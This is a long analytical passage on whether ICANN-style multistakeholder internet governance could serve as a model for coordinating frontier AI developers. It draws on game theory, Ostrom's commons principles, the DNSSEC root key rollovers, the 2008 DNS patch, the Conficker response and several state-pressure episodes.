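*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known danger point can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. If a large country knew that warming beyond 2°C would be catastrophic, and was confident that enough others would cut their emissions, it would gain by making the cut that kept warming below that point. In experiments on such games, people tend to cooperate, especially when they can talk and see what others are doing. But the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed that the game reverts to a prisoner's dilemma when players are unsure where the danger point is.

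Nobody knows how capable an AI model would have to be to cause an existential catastrophe, or whether there is a single threshold, so each developer can tell itself that its next model is still safe. Research that located the danger more precisely could make cooperation easier, even if the researchers could not enforce anything.

### How much harm one holdout can do

In *Why cooperate?* (2007), Barrett classified global public goods partly by whose effort determines the result. These goods are benefits that nobody can be prevented from enjoying, such as the absence of smallpox. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort. According to Resources for the Future, one country would have good reason to pay for it alone if the alternative were extinction.

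Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the result depends on whoever does least. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* uses the example of an island whose people build dykes against flooding, where the lowest dyke determines how safe everyone is. The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia lost its functioning government in 1991, and Resources for the Future doubted that eradication would have succeeded if that had happened by 1977.

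The five tasks fall into different categories. Assessing a danger is close to a single-best-effort good, since one excellent laboratory can discover that a model helps people make a virus and then warn everyone else. Keeping such models out of use is closer to a weakest-link good, because one careless developer can undo the work of the rest.

Smallpox was also an easier case than AI. Every country wanted the disease gone, and each had reason to do its part as long as the others did theirs. The weak links mostly lacked money and staff, so richer countries could help them. Even then, *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) found that the money was hard to raise, although the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs. In an AI race, the weakest link may be a rich, well-staffed company that profits from refusing to do its part.

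If each developer's risk is independent of the others', one developer reduces the total risk less by stopping when more developers are racing. Suppose there are ten developers and each has a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If one developer stopped, that chance would fall by only about three percentage points, to about 37%.

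Suppose nine of the ten adopt a safety rule that cuts their risk to 0.5% each, while the tenth stays at 5%. The total risk falls from about 40% to about 9%. If the tenth also adopted the rule, the total would be just under 5%. So a voluntary rule that most developers follow could remove most of the danger, which is a better result than the dyke example suggests. But the value of partial adoption depends heavily on who the holdouts are. If the tenth developer is reckless and has a 50% chance of failure, the total is about 52% even though the other nine follow the rule.

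Independence is a strong assumption, because developers that share methods, staff and safety tests might all make the same mistake. If all ten could only fail together, the chance of catastrophe would be 5% rather than 40%. But competition could raise every developer's risk at once.

Even a low annual risk of failure adds up over time. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years is about 39%. A network operator could probably tolerate that risk of a serious outage, but it would be unacceptable for extinction. Keeping the fifty-year risk below 1% would require an annual risk below about one in 5,000.

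### Why the root zone is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a resource that everyone needs and one party can withhold. The root zone became a chokepoint because names have to be unique, so operators converge on a single list. Whoever controls the entries in that list gains power over everyone who wants to be on it.

AI models do not have to be unique in this way. Two companies can train incompatible models and both sell them successfully, and a model can be useful to a customer whether or not anyone else uses it. A developer that ignored a safety body's rules would lose nothing comparable to a place in the root zone.

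In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the speaker dismissed calls for global AI governance, saying that AI has "no centralized root zone" and no equilibrium that would give its developers and users a shared interest in a common institution. The race table does have an equilibrium, but in that equilibrium both developers race.

According to the same speech, ICANN had an unusually easy start. Domain names were a new resource, and only the United States government had authority over them. Even so, that government planned to give up control by September 2000 but kept it until October 2016. A new body for AI would enter a field where powerful states already have strong interests, some of them military.

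In the CircleID discussion, Mark Datysgeld likewise called the single root a chokepoint that nobody is likely to reproduce. By contrast, people can copy an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces), retrain the model and run it wherever they like. He said that existing open models could already do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. This is one participant's opinion, and models small enough for such a card are far less capable than the largest ones. But his point about copies is hard to answer, because a chokepoint further up the supply chain comes too late once anybody can download a dangerous model.

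The advanced chips used to train the largest models are the best candidate for an AI chokepoint. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. Large data centres are another point of control, because they use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide, and a cloud company can cut off a customer's access in the middle of a training run. If suppliers enforced a rule at these points, they could stop a defiant developer from training its next large model.

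Chips would still make a weaker chokepoint than the root zone. ICANN can remove an accredited registrar at any time, but a chip keeps working after it is sold unless its maker has built in a remote lock. Chips also have many uses, so a supplier that wanted to block only dangerous training would need to know what its customers were doing with them, which brings back the problem of checking compliance. Better training methods may also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires.

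The power of the root zone also discourages competitors, because a rival root is nearly worthless to the first operator that adopts it when nobody else uses it yet. Attempts to withhold chips, by contrast, give the excluded party a strong reason to make its own, because a rival chip factory is valuable immediately, even to one country.

An open, private body would also have to persuade chip suppliers to turn away paying customers. Suppliers might do so if governments required it, and governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, but then governments would hold most of the power. Datysgeld thought such controls could reduce the scale of AI use through official channels but would probably favour large companies and leave other routes open.

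### When the most optimistic judge decides

Well-meaning developers can cause a catastrophe, as can greedy or reckless ones. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories each have a copy of a model that is too dangerous to release. Each laboratory examines it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any one of them can release it, the chance of a release is about 65%, because a single mistake is enough. If a release needed the agreement of at least six of the ten, the chance would be about one in 7,000.

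In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic among them tends to decide for everybody. The philosophers recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's judgment and sometimes hold back even when they believe the action is right.

This supports the way internet bodies work. A mailing list brings many people's judgments together, and rough consensus requires participants to answer objections before they go ahead. But the benefit disappears if a participant who loses the argument can release the model anyway. An engineer who disagrees with the IETF can also release her own protocol, but if she is wrong, it usually just fails to catch on.

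The figures again assume that the laboratories make independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote won't help. An international body that standardised safety testing too early could make this worse. It would probably be wise to keep several testing teams with different methods, even if that means less of the uniformity that standards bodies usually want.

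Openness creates a further difficulty because evidence about a danger may itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help an untrained person make a pandemic virus, testers need a detailed list of the steps at which people usually fail. The IETF's openness is excellent for finding faults in a protocol, but the same openness here would mean publishing a list that would help anyone who wanted to make the virus.

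Software engineers have a partial solution. Someone who finds a security flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and publishes the details after a fix is ready. That works when a fix will arrive in a few months, but a recipe for a virus may never have a fix. It also works only if few people know the secret. If 100 people know it and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 63%.

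ICANN's key ceremony suggests a compromise, since ICANN publishes the procedure but never the key. An AI safety body could similarly publish its method, the names of its testers and the result while keeping the test questions secret. Outsiders could not check the evidence themselves, so they would have to trust the testers on the most important point. A single engineer with a correct objection can stop an IETF draft, but an engineer reviewing the AI safety body's work might never see the material she would need to object to.

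### Is ICANN a model of a well-run commons?

The most respectable theory supporting self-government comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. Some groups had looked after these resources for centuries, although many economists had expected such resources to collapse unless a government or a private owner took over. Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements shared. The table compares these principles with ICANN and with a possible body for frontier AI.

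| Ostrom's principle | ICANN | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Yes: one root zone and a list of accredited companies | Partly: few companies train the largest models, but copies can spread |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly: country-code operators make their own policies | Possible |
| A say for those who must follow the rules | Yes for registries and registrars, less for ordinary users | Easy to arrange for developers, hard for everyone at risk |
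| Monitoring | Complaints and audits | Difficult: much of the work happens on private machines |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Notice, suspension, loss of accreditation | Suitable for a late report, not for a catastrophic release |
| Cheap and quick settlement of disputes | Partly: a review panel should take six months | Possible, but too slow in an emergency |
| Governments that accept the group's right to organise | Largely, since American oversight ended in 2016 | Doubtful where states see a military interest |
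| Several layers of organisation | Registries, registrars and their customers | Possible |

ICANN fits Ostrom's principles fairly well, but this does not show that they explain its success. The groups she studied were strongly tempted to take too much, because every fish one person caught was one fewer for the others. When one operator uses the root zone, just as much of it is left for everyone else, and it becomes more useful to them. ICANN could probably follow the principles badly and still keep most operators on its root.

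The regional registries are a closer comparison, because the older type of internet address is in limited supply and an address that one network uses is unavailable to others. Their members had to agree on how to ration the remaining addresses. But even here, every member wanted accurate records.

Ostrom's groups also had advantages that frontier developers lack. Their members often lived near one another, expected to stay for generations and could see who was taking too much. A damaged pasture gave some warning and might recover. Light penalties for a first offence make sense under those conditions, since the group will survive the offence and the offender may have made a mistake. They make less sense for an existential risk, because the group might not survive the first offence.

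Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applied Ostrom's principles to AI inside a company. He treats them as rules that change how employees and AI agents interact, to make cooperation advantageous. This seems a promising use, because a company has clear boundaries and can shut down an agent that misbehaves. He also draws on the theory that evolution acts on groups as well as individuals. Selfishness can be an advantage within a group, but groups whose members cooperate often outcompete other groups. A company faces this kind of competition from its rivals. Humanity has no rival group, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect that the companies will learn to cooperate with each other in time.

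### How the game can change

The case against an ICANN for AI is weaker than it looks if the race table describes only part of the problem. Much of the practical work of AI safety is coordination. Developers can learn from each other's accidents if they report them in the same format, and no one gains by using a format that others can't read. If websites and banks agree on how an AI agent should prove its identity, an agent that uses another method will be locked out, just as an operator on the wrong root would be. Shared test methods let customers and governments compare models. Open technical bodies are good at producing this kind of agreement, and some are already working on agent protocols, the formats that AI agents use to exchange messages.

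A common format for accident reports does not, however, make a company report an embarrassing accident. Developers may also argue for tests that favour their own models, and a shared test does not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. Still, agreements on formats and tests make later rules easier to enforce, because inspectors can check a promise much more easily once everybody has agreed on what to measure.

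A problem can also change from one type to the other. Stein described how countries once treated radio frequencies as a matter of coordination, since no one wanted two stations to interfere. As more countries wanted to broadcast, those left without a usable frequency preferred interference to silence and began to demand planned shares. AI agent identity could change in the same way if a few companies used the shared system to keep out competitors.

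Repetition can also change a race, because developers release model after model and watch each other. Suppose two developers start with restraint, and each will race in every later round if the other ever does. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 in every round. If p is the probability that there will be another round, restraint is worth 3/(1 − p) in total and breaking the agreement is worth 4 + p/(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good whenever p is one-third or more, which is not a demanding condition.

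The result depends on how quickly the other side notices. If detection takes one extra round, the racer collects 4 twice, and p has to be at least 58%. The result also depends on the winner gaining no permanent advantage. If the winner keeps its 4 in every later round because the loser can never catch up, no value of p makes restraint worthwhile. Some people in the AI industry expect such a lead, and if they believe it, they will behave as though the game has only one round.

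Stein doubted that repeated interaction would often lead states to cooperate, because states can disappear and so cannot count on an endless game, and because the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation dominates. An existential risk raises the stakes further and could end the game. Retaliation is also harder to target in AI than in trade. A country can answer a tariff with a tariff on the country that imposed it, but a developer that responds to a rival's racing by racing faster increases the danger to everyone.

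Outside pressure may be more reliable. Suppose the government imposes a fine of 2 on a developer that races while the other does not, but fines nobody if both race, because the agreement has then collapsed.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither developer wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however. The fine has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each developer holds back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An open body can help by bringing developers together, making their conduct visible and building their confidence that others will hold back. Such confidence helped people cooperate in the experiments with a known danger point.

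The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its member states threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, according to *Earth stewardship*. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate agreement that would likewise reserve trade benefits for its members. An equivalent rule for AI might allow only developers who pass a shared test to buy advanced chips or sell to governments.

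A private body could write that test, but it would rely on states to impose the penalty. This might work well for companies, since most frontier developers need to operate in a few large markets. It would be much harder if the racers were states, because no higher authority could fine them, and other countries would hesitate to cut off trade with an economy as large as the United States or China.

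## How the bodies have performed in technical emergencies and planned changes

If the theory is right, internet bodies should handle technical problems well when everyone wants them fixed, and less well when an opponent benefits from them. Their record includes both kinds of problem. ICANN has replaced the root zone's master key twice, in 2018 and 2026. In 2008, software makers secretly prepared a fix for a flaw that let attackers forge answers to domain name lookups. Soon afterwards, researchers and registries tried to stop the author of a computer worm from sending it instructions.

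### The key change that ICANN postponed

Replacing the master key is risky because a resolver that checks DNSSEC but lacks the new key rejects genuine answers as well as forged ones, so its users cannot reach websites by name. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, reported that before the first change, up to 13% of internet users stood to lose service in the worst case.

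ICANN had committed to replacing the key after about five years. It began planning in 2013, paused while the United States government arranged to give up its oversight, and resumed in 2015. It created the new key in October 2016 and added it to the root zone on 11 July 2017, three months before the planned switch on 11 October. Most resolver software automatically accepts a new key once it has been in the root zone for 30 days, signed with the old key. The wait prevents someone who has stolen the old key from immediately installing a key of their own.

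Some resolvers had a recent feature that reported their trusted keys to the root servers. In data from Müller and colleagues, about 8% of the reporting resolvers still lacked the new key when the 30 days ended in August, and the share did not fall in September. In a message, ICANN put the figure at about 4% of some 12,000 resolvers. Neither figure measured how many people depended on those resolvers, because a single resolver could serve one laptop or a million homes.

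ICANN postponed the switch to the new key on 27 September, two weeks before it was due. Verisign, which would have published the newly signed root zone, supported the decision. In *A closer look at postponing of root zone KSK rollover decision* (CircleID, 2017), Verisign noted that the plan had allowed for a delay from the start and that there was no urgent security reason to change the key. The old key still worked, so the delay did little harm.

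By early 2018, the share of reporting addresses with only the old key had grown, and many of those addresses were new. In March, researchers compared ICANN's reports with all the queries that reached one root server. Many of the addresses with only the old key had sent a single report and fewer than ten other queries, often for the domain of the same VPN company, which routes customers' traffic through its own network. The company had built a resolver into its app and included only the old key, which made the internet look much less prepared for the change than it was. The researchers contacted the company on 17 April, and the number of reports showing only the old key dropped sharply after it updated its desktop software.

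ICANN published a revised plan in February 2018, took comments for two months and consulted three expert committees. Most of the advice was to proceed, but Murphy reported in *ICANN faces critical choice as security experts warn against key rollover* (2018) that five of the security committee's 22 members wanted a further delay. According to ICANN's *SSAC Comment on the Updated Plan for Continuing the Root KSK Rollover* (2018), they wanted more research and outreach, using new techniques that gave a better picture of who might lose service.

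The Board voted to go ahead on 16 September. In its resolution, *Proceeding with KSK Rollover* (ICANN, 2018), it said the change would harm far fewer than 0.5% of users, the limit the community had set. It also argued that further delay could lead people to believe the key would never change and to build it into equipment that was hard to update. The director Avri Doria voted against. She warned in her dissent that the lack of an external, peer-reviewed study of the risks could prove a problem (Murphy, *KSK vote was NOT unanimous*, 2018). According to ICANN (2018), its chief executive, Göran Marby, made the final decision.

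ICANN switched the root's keys on 11 October 2018. Resolvers can keep a copy of the root's key list for up to two days, so they changed over at different times. One large European internet provider fetched a fresh copy of the old list just before the switch, which gave it nearly two days to see how other networks fared.

Müller and colleagues tested 35,719 resolver addresses through RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers. About 2.7% of the resolvers returned errors at some point after the switch, and another 2.1% stopped checking signatures, though not always because of the new key. In 359 cases, a jump in requests for the root's keys was clearer evidence that the new key caused the problem. Of those, 218 recovered within an hour, 138 took longer, and three were still failing when the measurements ended. The researchers attributed a widely reported outage at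 the Irish provider Eir to the switch.

Measurements presented at ICANN (2018) suggested that the change may have affected between 0.1% and 0.2% of users. ICANN said disruption never approached 0.5% of users, the level at which it would have reversed the change. Nearly four billion people were online in 2018, so this limit would have allowed almost 20 million to lose service. That is reasonable for a fault that an operator can fix in an hour, but too high for one that kills people.

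The experts misjudged one consequence of the rollover. In ICANN's *RSSAC039* (2018), the committee of root server operators saw little risk that misconfigured resolvers would send more traffic afterward. In January 2019, ICANN marked the old key as revoked, which everyone expected to be uneventful. By 21 March, Verisign's root servers were receiving 1.15 billion requests a day for the root's keys, 75 times as many as before the rollover, according to its *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019). The mistake was survivable because these requests made up only about 7% of Verisign's normal root traffic.

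### The second change, in October 2026

ICANN originally meant to replace the key every three years, but the second change came eight years after the first. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, explained that the pandemic disrupted key ceremonies. ICANN then discarded a key it had made in 2023 because the manufacturer no longer supported the devices that protected it. It created another in 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before the switch.

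Even after this long preparation, two measurements of readiness gave very different results. Wessels and Arends found that after about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys had the new one. Geoff Huston, a scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, used online advertisements to test the resolvers of ordinary users. He reported in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) that fewer than 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures appeared to have the new key in April 2026.

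Wessels and Arends counted resolvers and Huston counted users, so their figures measure different things. Many resolvers also did not support Huston's test. Among users whose resolvers seemed to support it, slightly under half appeared to have the new key, which Huston called improbable. He added another query to check the result. Among all users behind signature-checking resolvers, the share who appeared to have the new key then fell from 17% to 12%, while 7% gave a clear sign of lacking it.

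The test probably mistook some resolvers for others. It relied on an error message that prompts a user's device to try another resolver, so one result could combine answers from several machines. The domain name system keeps no record that would let a researcher separate them. ICANN therefore had to decide without knowing how many people would lose service, even though nobody had a reason to hide information.

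ICANN spent the last months before the switch on outreach. In August it issued a guide in seven languages that told operators how to check their systems and repair failures (ICANN, 2026). It switched keys on 11 October and announced four days later that the change had finished as planned. It also said that it had received reports of affected systems, was assessing them and would keep monitoring, according to a notice from JPRS, the company that operates Japan's .jp domain (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026).

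Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in a German newsletter, found no large public outages in the first two days of the root zone key change. But an administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could not look up signed domains, so messages had piled up. The owner of an ASUS router said its software had only the old key. Failures like these are easy to miss from outside because each affects a small number of people, who may not know that a key has changed.

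ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, which leaves three months in which it can return to that key. The next change will also replace the type of signature, with a new key introduced in 2027 and the old type retired in 2029. ICANN consulted the public on this change for two months and received 12 submissions, according to its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). That is few for a change to the starting point of every DNSSEC check, and a consultation on an equally technical AI rule might not attract many more.

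### The secret patch of 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a quick way to make resolvers accept forged addresses. A resolver puts a number from 0 to 65,535 on each query and accepts the first reply with the same number. Before then, an attacker could send many forged replies with guessed numbers, but if the genuine reply arrived first, the resolver stored it, often for hours. The attacker then had to wait for that copy to expire before trying again.

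Kaminsky found that an attacker could keep trying without waiting for the resolver's stored answer to expire. The attacker asks the resolver for names that do not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver has no stored answer for them, so each name gives the attacker a new chance to send a forged reply. That reply includes a false address for the server that handles all of example.com. Once the resolver accepts one forged reply, the attacker can send everybody who uses that resolver to a fake version of any site in the domain.

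If 100 forged replies arrive before each genuine one, each try has a 100 in 65,536 chance of a match. An attacker would then have an even chance of success after about 450 tries, which might take only seconds. The fix was to send each query from a randomly chosen port, a number that identifies a connection on a computer, so that a forged reply has to match the port as well. With about 64,000 ports available, the attacker needs roughly 29 million tries for an even chance.

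Kaminsky told Paul Vixie about the flaw. Vixie was an engineer who had long worked on BIND, the most widely used domain name software. On 31 March 2008, sixteen people met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle and agreed to use random ports as the fix. They also agreed to release their patches on the same day, since an early patch from one company could have revealed the flaw in everyone else's products. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, helped bring in other vendors.

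Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of BIND and others released their patches on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate until then, to give operators about a month to install the patches. On 21 July, one researcher published a good guess at the flaw, and a security company that already knew the details posted them by mistake. Attack code appeared within days. In late July, about half the people who used Kaminsky's online test still had a vulnerable resolver, down from 86% just after the release. These people had chosen to take the test, so the share among all users may have been quite different.

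No multistakeholder body made the main decisions. Kaminsky chose whom to tell, and each vendor decided to change its own software. The IETF published formal advice on resisting forged answers in January 2009, six months after the patches, although its participants had begun work on a draft before Kaminsky's discovery. The open community already knew about the remedy, random ports, which the mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein had used in his own software for years. Most vendors had not copied him, and it took a secret meeting about an imminent danger to get the large ones to do so.

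The patch made the flaw harder to exploit but did not remove it. In August 2008, the Russian physicist Evgeniy Polyakov used a very fast local connection to insert a forged answer into a patched server in about ten hours. DNSSEC is a more complete fix, and the scare gave people a reason to adopt it, but ICANN and Verisign did not sign the root zone until 2010.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before, infecting millions of computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Each infected computer used the date to work out a new list of domain names every day and tried to contact them, because a fixed web address would have been easy to shut down. The worm's author could calculate the same list and needed to register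 only one of the names to send the computers instructions.

Researchers reverse-engineered the Conficker worm and learned to calculate the same lists of domain names that it did. Rick Wesson, who ran a small security company, began registering the names himself. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition that included ICANN, Verisign and several other registries, security companies and researchers. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. The volunteers became known as the Conficker Working Group.

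The author responded by making the lists much longer.

| Version | First seen | Names per day | Domain endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C | March 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | About 110 |

Each day, a computer infected with version C of the worm tried 500 of that day's 50,000 domain names. If the worm's author registered one of them, each infected computer had a 1% chance of trying it that day, so about 10,000 in every million would receive the instructions. The defenders therefore had to block all 50,000 every day. The worm also accepted only instructions with its author's digital signature, so defenders who controlled a name could count the infected computers that contacted it but could not order them to remove the worm.

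Most of the new domain endings were country codes, over which ICANN has little control. But ICANN's staff knew the people who operated them and helped the group contact more than a hundred registries in about three weeks. Most registries voluntarily agreed to block or reserve the names. ICANN did not use its power to impose a temporary policy on the generic endings.

Blocking had to be selective because the lists sometimes included names that other people already owned. One of version B's names for 13 March 2009 was wnsux.com, which belonged to Southwest Airlines. Blocking it would have cut off its legitimate owner, but leaving it alone would have flooded the airline with queries from infected computers.

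The first of April passed quietly. About a week later, the author sent an update to some infected computers through direct connections between them, a method that version C had added. The registries had closed the route they controlled, but they had no control over these connections. The update installed a fake antivirus product and a program for sending spam.

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a report on the episode, *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned* (January 2011). Its interviewees thought the group's greatest success was preventing Conficker's author from using the domain names to control the infected computers, and they praised the cooperation between companies that normally competed. They thought the group's greatest failure was not getting those computers cleaned, and many complained that the US government had contributed very little. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*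 (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that about a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

Registries also worried that blocking names in an emergency might breach their contracts with ICANN. In October 2009, ICANN introduced a quick procedure that lets a registry facing a security threat request a waiver, even after it has acted. This is a sensible way to learn from an emergency, but it does not compel an unwilling registry to help.

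### Where the speed came from

Small groups whose members already trusted one another worked fastest. ICANN's formal process took about five years from the start of planning to the first key change, but it made the objections public and recorded the reasons for the decision. Alvestrand's remedy for slow consensus was to let trusted leaders act within a clear mission. But nobody had given Kaminsky's sixteen people a mission in 2008; they happened to know about the flaw and control the software. The operators and users at risk had no say in how long they would unknowingly stay exposed.

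Formal institutions may still deserve some of the credit, because engineers get to know one another at IETF meetings and operators' conferences. ICANN's contacts with country-code registries were probably its most useful contribution against Conficker. If such relationships were important, founding a similar body for AI after an emergency has begun would not help much, because its members would first need years of ordinary work together. They would also need to agree beforehand on who could join the small group and who would review its decisions afterwards.

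Someone might copy a stolen AI model around the world in a weekend, and even the small groups were much slower than that. The vendors took 99 days to prepare the patch, and the registries took about three weeks to organise against version C. People who had rehearsed might be faster, and ICANN's Board has the formal power to act within days. But none of these cases tested that power, and hosts everywhere would still have to obey the Board's order.

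The risks of the key changes were also unusually easy to manage. ICANN could postpone the changes with little disruption, agree in advance on how much harm would justify reversing them, and watch the effects build up over two days. An AI developer could do some of this by releasing a model to a few customers first and setting conditions for withdrawing it. That would work for a hosted model, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

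The participants had little to lose by cooperating. Vendors wanted their products to be secure, and the names that registries blocked were mostly strings of random letters that nobody wanted to buy. A frontier AI developer that withdrew its best model would lose a large part of its income, perhaps to a rival that kept selling. The internet cases show that competitors can share secrets and act together under pressure, which is encouraging for emergencies that threaten all of them and that they can fix without losing much.

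The Conficker worm is the most informative case involving a hostile party, because its author watched what the defenders did and adapted. Volunteers kept the worm from getting instructions through domain names, but only for as long as they kept working, and only because the author was outside the group that controlled the names. If one large registry had sided with the author, the worm would have had a dependable channel for instructions, whatever the other registries did. In an AI emergency, the party that needs stopping might be one of the developers or governments whose cooperation the response depends on.

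## What happened when states, courts and owners pressed on the bodies

Technical emergencies rarely put the internet bodies in conflict with anyone who has power over them. Governments, judges and owners have caused such conflicts several times since 1998, and someone outside the body involved often made the final decision.

### Jon Postel and the root servers

In January 1998, before ICANN existed, the computer scientist Jon Postel ran the IANA functions from the University of Southern California. Network Solutions, which Verisign later bought, registered .com names and operated the main root server, from which the others copied the root zone. Both depended on the United States government. According to Weinberg's *ICANN, "Internet Stability," and New Top Level Domains*, Postel's university had a contract with the Defense Department, and Network Solutions had an agreement with the National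 Science Foundation.

Many engineers resented the Network Solutions monopoly. In 1996, Postel suggested up to 150 new generic endings run by competing registries, but a later committee cut the number to seven. In *Jon Postel's papers*, a discussion on an internet history mailing list, one participant recalled that Postel feared Network Solutions would refuse to add the new endings to the root zone.

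On 28 January, Postel emailed eight of the twelve organisations that operated root servers and asked them to copy the root zone, the top level of the domain name system, from a machine at his university instead. All eight did so, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012), though Tech Monitor, a trade publication, counted five. Users noticed nothing because both machines had the same data, but Postel had shown that he could change where root servers got the root zone by sending an email.

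The government objected within days. According to the mailing list, another operator told Network Solutions about the request, and the complaint reached Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy. Magaziner phoned Postel and the university's lawyers around 30 January, and Postel reversed the change, which he called a test. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, had a taped interview in which Magaziner said Postel suggested calling it a test to save face. The participants were recalling these events years later and disagree on some details. But Antony (1998), in a message from the time, also cites the Washington Post's report that Postel was "ordered" to point the servers back.

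The government may not have had the legal right to give this order. Weinberg describes its authority over domain names as murky and contested, and the government might have struggled to instruct the root operators in London, Stockholm and Tokyo. The operators had followed Postel because they trusted him. But he worked for a government contractor and gave way, so nobody found out what would have happened if he had refused.

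When asked in February 1998 who would decide on the new domain endings, Postel told the Los Angeles Times, in *Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, that the only workable plan was one "that essentially everyone agrees to". He sent the government ICANN's founding documents that autumn and died two weeks later. ICANN still took control of the root zone, mainly because Network Solutions ran the main server on government instructions and the government used its bargaining power to make the company accept ICANN's authority. The root zone was a chokepoint before ICANN existed, and a state gave ICANN control of it. A new body for AI would need whoever controls the chips or data centres to give it similar control.

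### How the United States gave up its oversight

The US Commerce Department had a contract with ICANN for the IANA functions, and its staff confirmed each change to the root zone. The confirmation was mostly clerical, but other governments disliked one country having even a formal veto. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the arrangement harder to defend. That October, the leaders of ICANN, the IETF, the Internet Society and the regional registries met in Montevideo and called for faster globalization of ICANN and the IANA functions.

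The US Commerce Department announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to give up its oversight of IANA, and asked ICANN to organise a plan for the transition. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of IANA's services, and keep the internet open. The department also said it would reject any plan that replaced its role with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation.

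Working groups spent about two years on the plan. Many participants wanted a new check on ICANN's Board to replace the American one, and these negotiations produced the Empowered Community's power to remove directors. The groups also tried to limit the influence of governments. Governments cannot vote when the community challenges a Board action that was based on advice from the Board's governmental committee.

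Opponents in the United States feared that authoritarian states would gain influence anyway. Rosenzweig, in *The ICANN Transition of Internet Governance*, cited a Washington Post editorial that pointed to China's attempt to push through a declaration on "Internet sovereignty" at a 2014 conference and to Russia's treatment of the entrepreneur Pavel Durov. Congress barred the Commerce Department from spending money on the transition, and the department extended ICANN's contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz led a campaign to block the transition, and Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, supported him. Two days before the contract ended, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas asked a federal court to stop the transition, arguing among other things that the government was giving away public property. The judge refused on 30 September, and the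 contract expired that night.

ICANN has operated without American oversight for ten years, and no government has taken over the root zone. The handover is good evidence that a powerful state will sometimes transfer control of a critical resource to a private body. But it took 31 months, came 18 years after the government first promised it, and nearly failed in the last week. The United States was also giving up a power it hardly used. A government that saw AI as central to its military strength would have much more to lose, and would probably want more than a clerical check.

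ICANN also stayed in California, where American courts, sanctions law and state officials still have authority over it.

### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. He asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Ukraine also asked the RIPE NCC, the regional registry that serves both countries, to withdraw the IP addresses of its Russian members. Fedorov argued that these steps would help people find reliable information instead of Russian propaganda.

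Marby refused on 2 March. ICANN could not carry out some of the request, because other companies issue website certificates and independent organisations operate the root servers. IANA could technically have asked for the removal of .ru from the root zone, but ICANN's policies did not allow it to do so at another country's request. Marby wrote that ICANN was "built to ensure that the Internet works" and had no authority to impose sanctions. He added that cutting off the domains would damage trust in the system and make it harder for people in the region to get information.

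The RIPE NCC also refused. Its board had resolved that political disputes and wars should not affect people's means of communication. The registry said it had to stay neutral to treat all network operators equally, and that its rules gave it no grounds to remove a member's addresses over the actions of the member's government.

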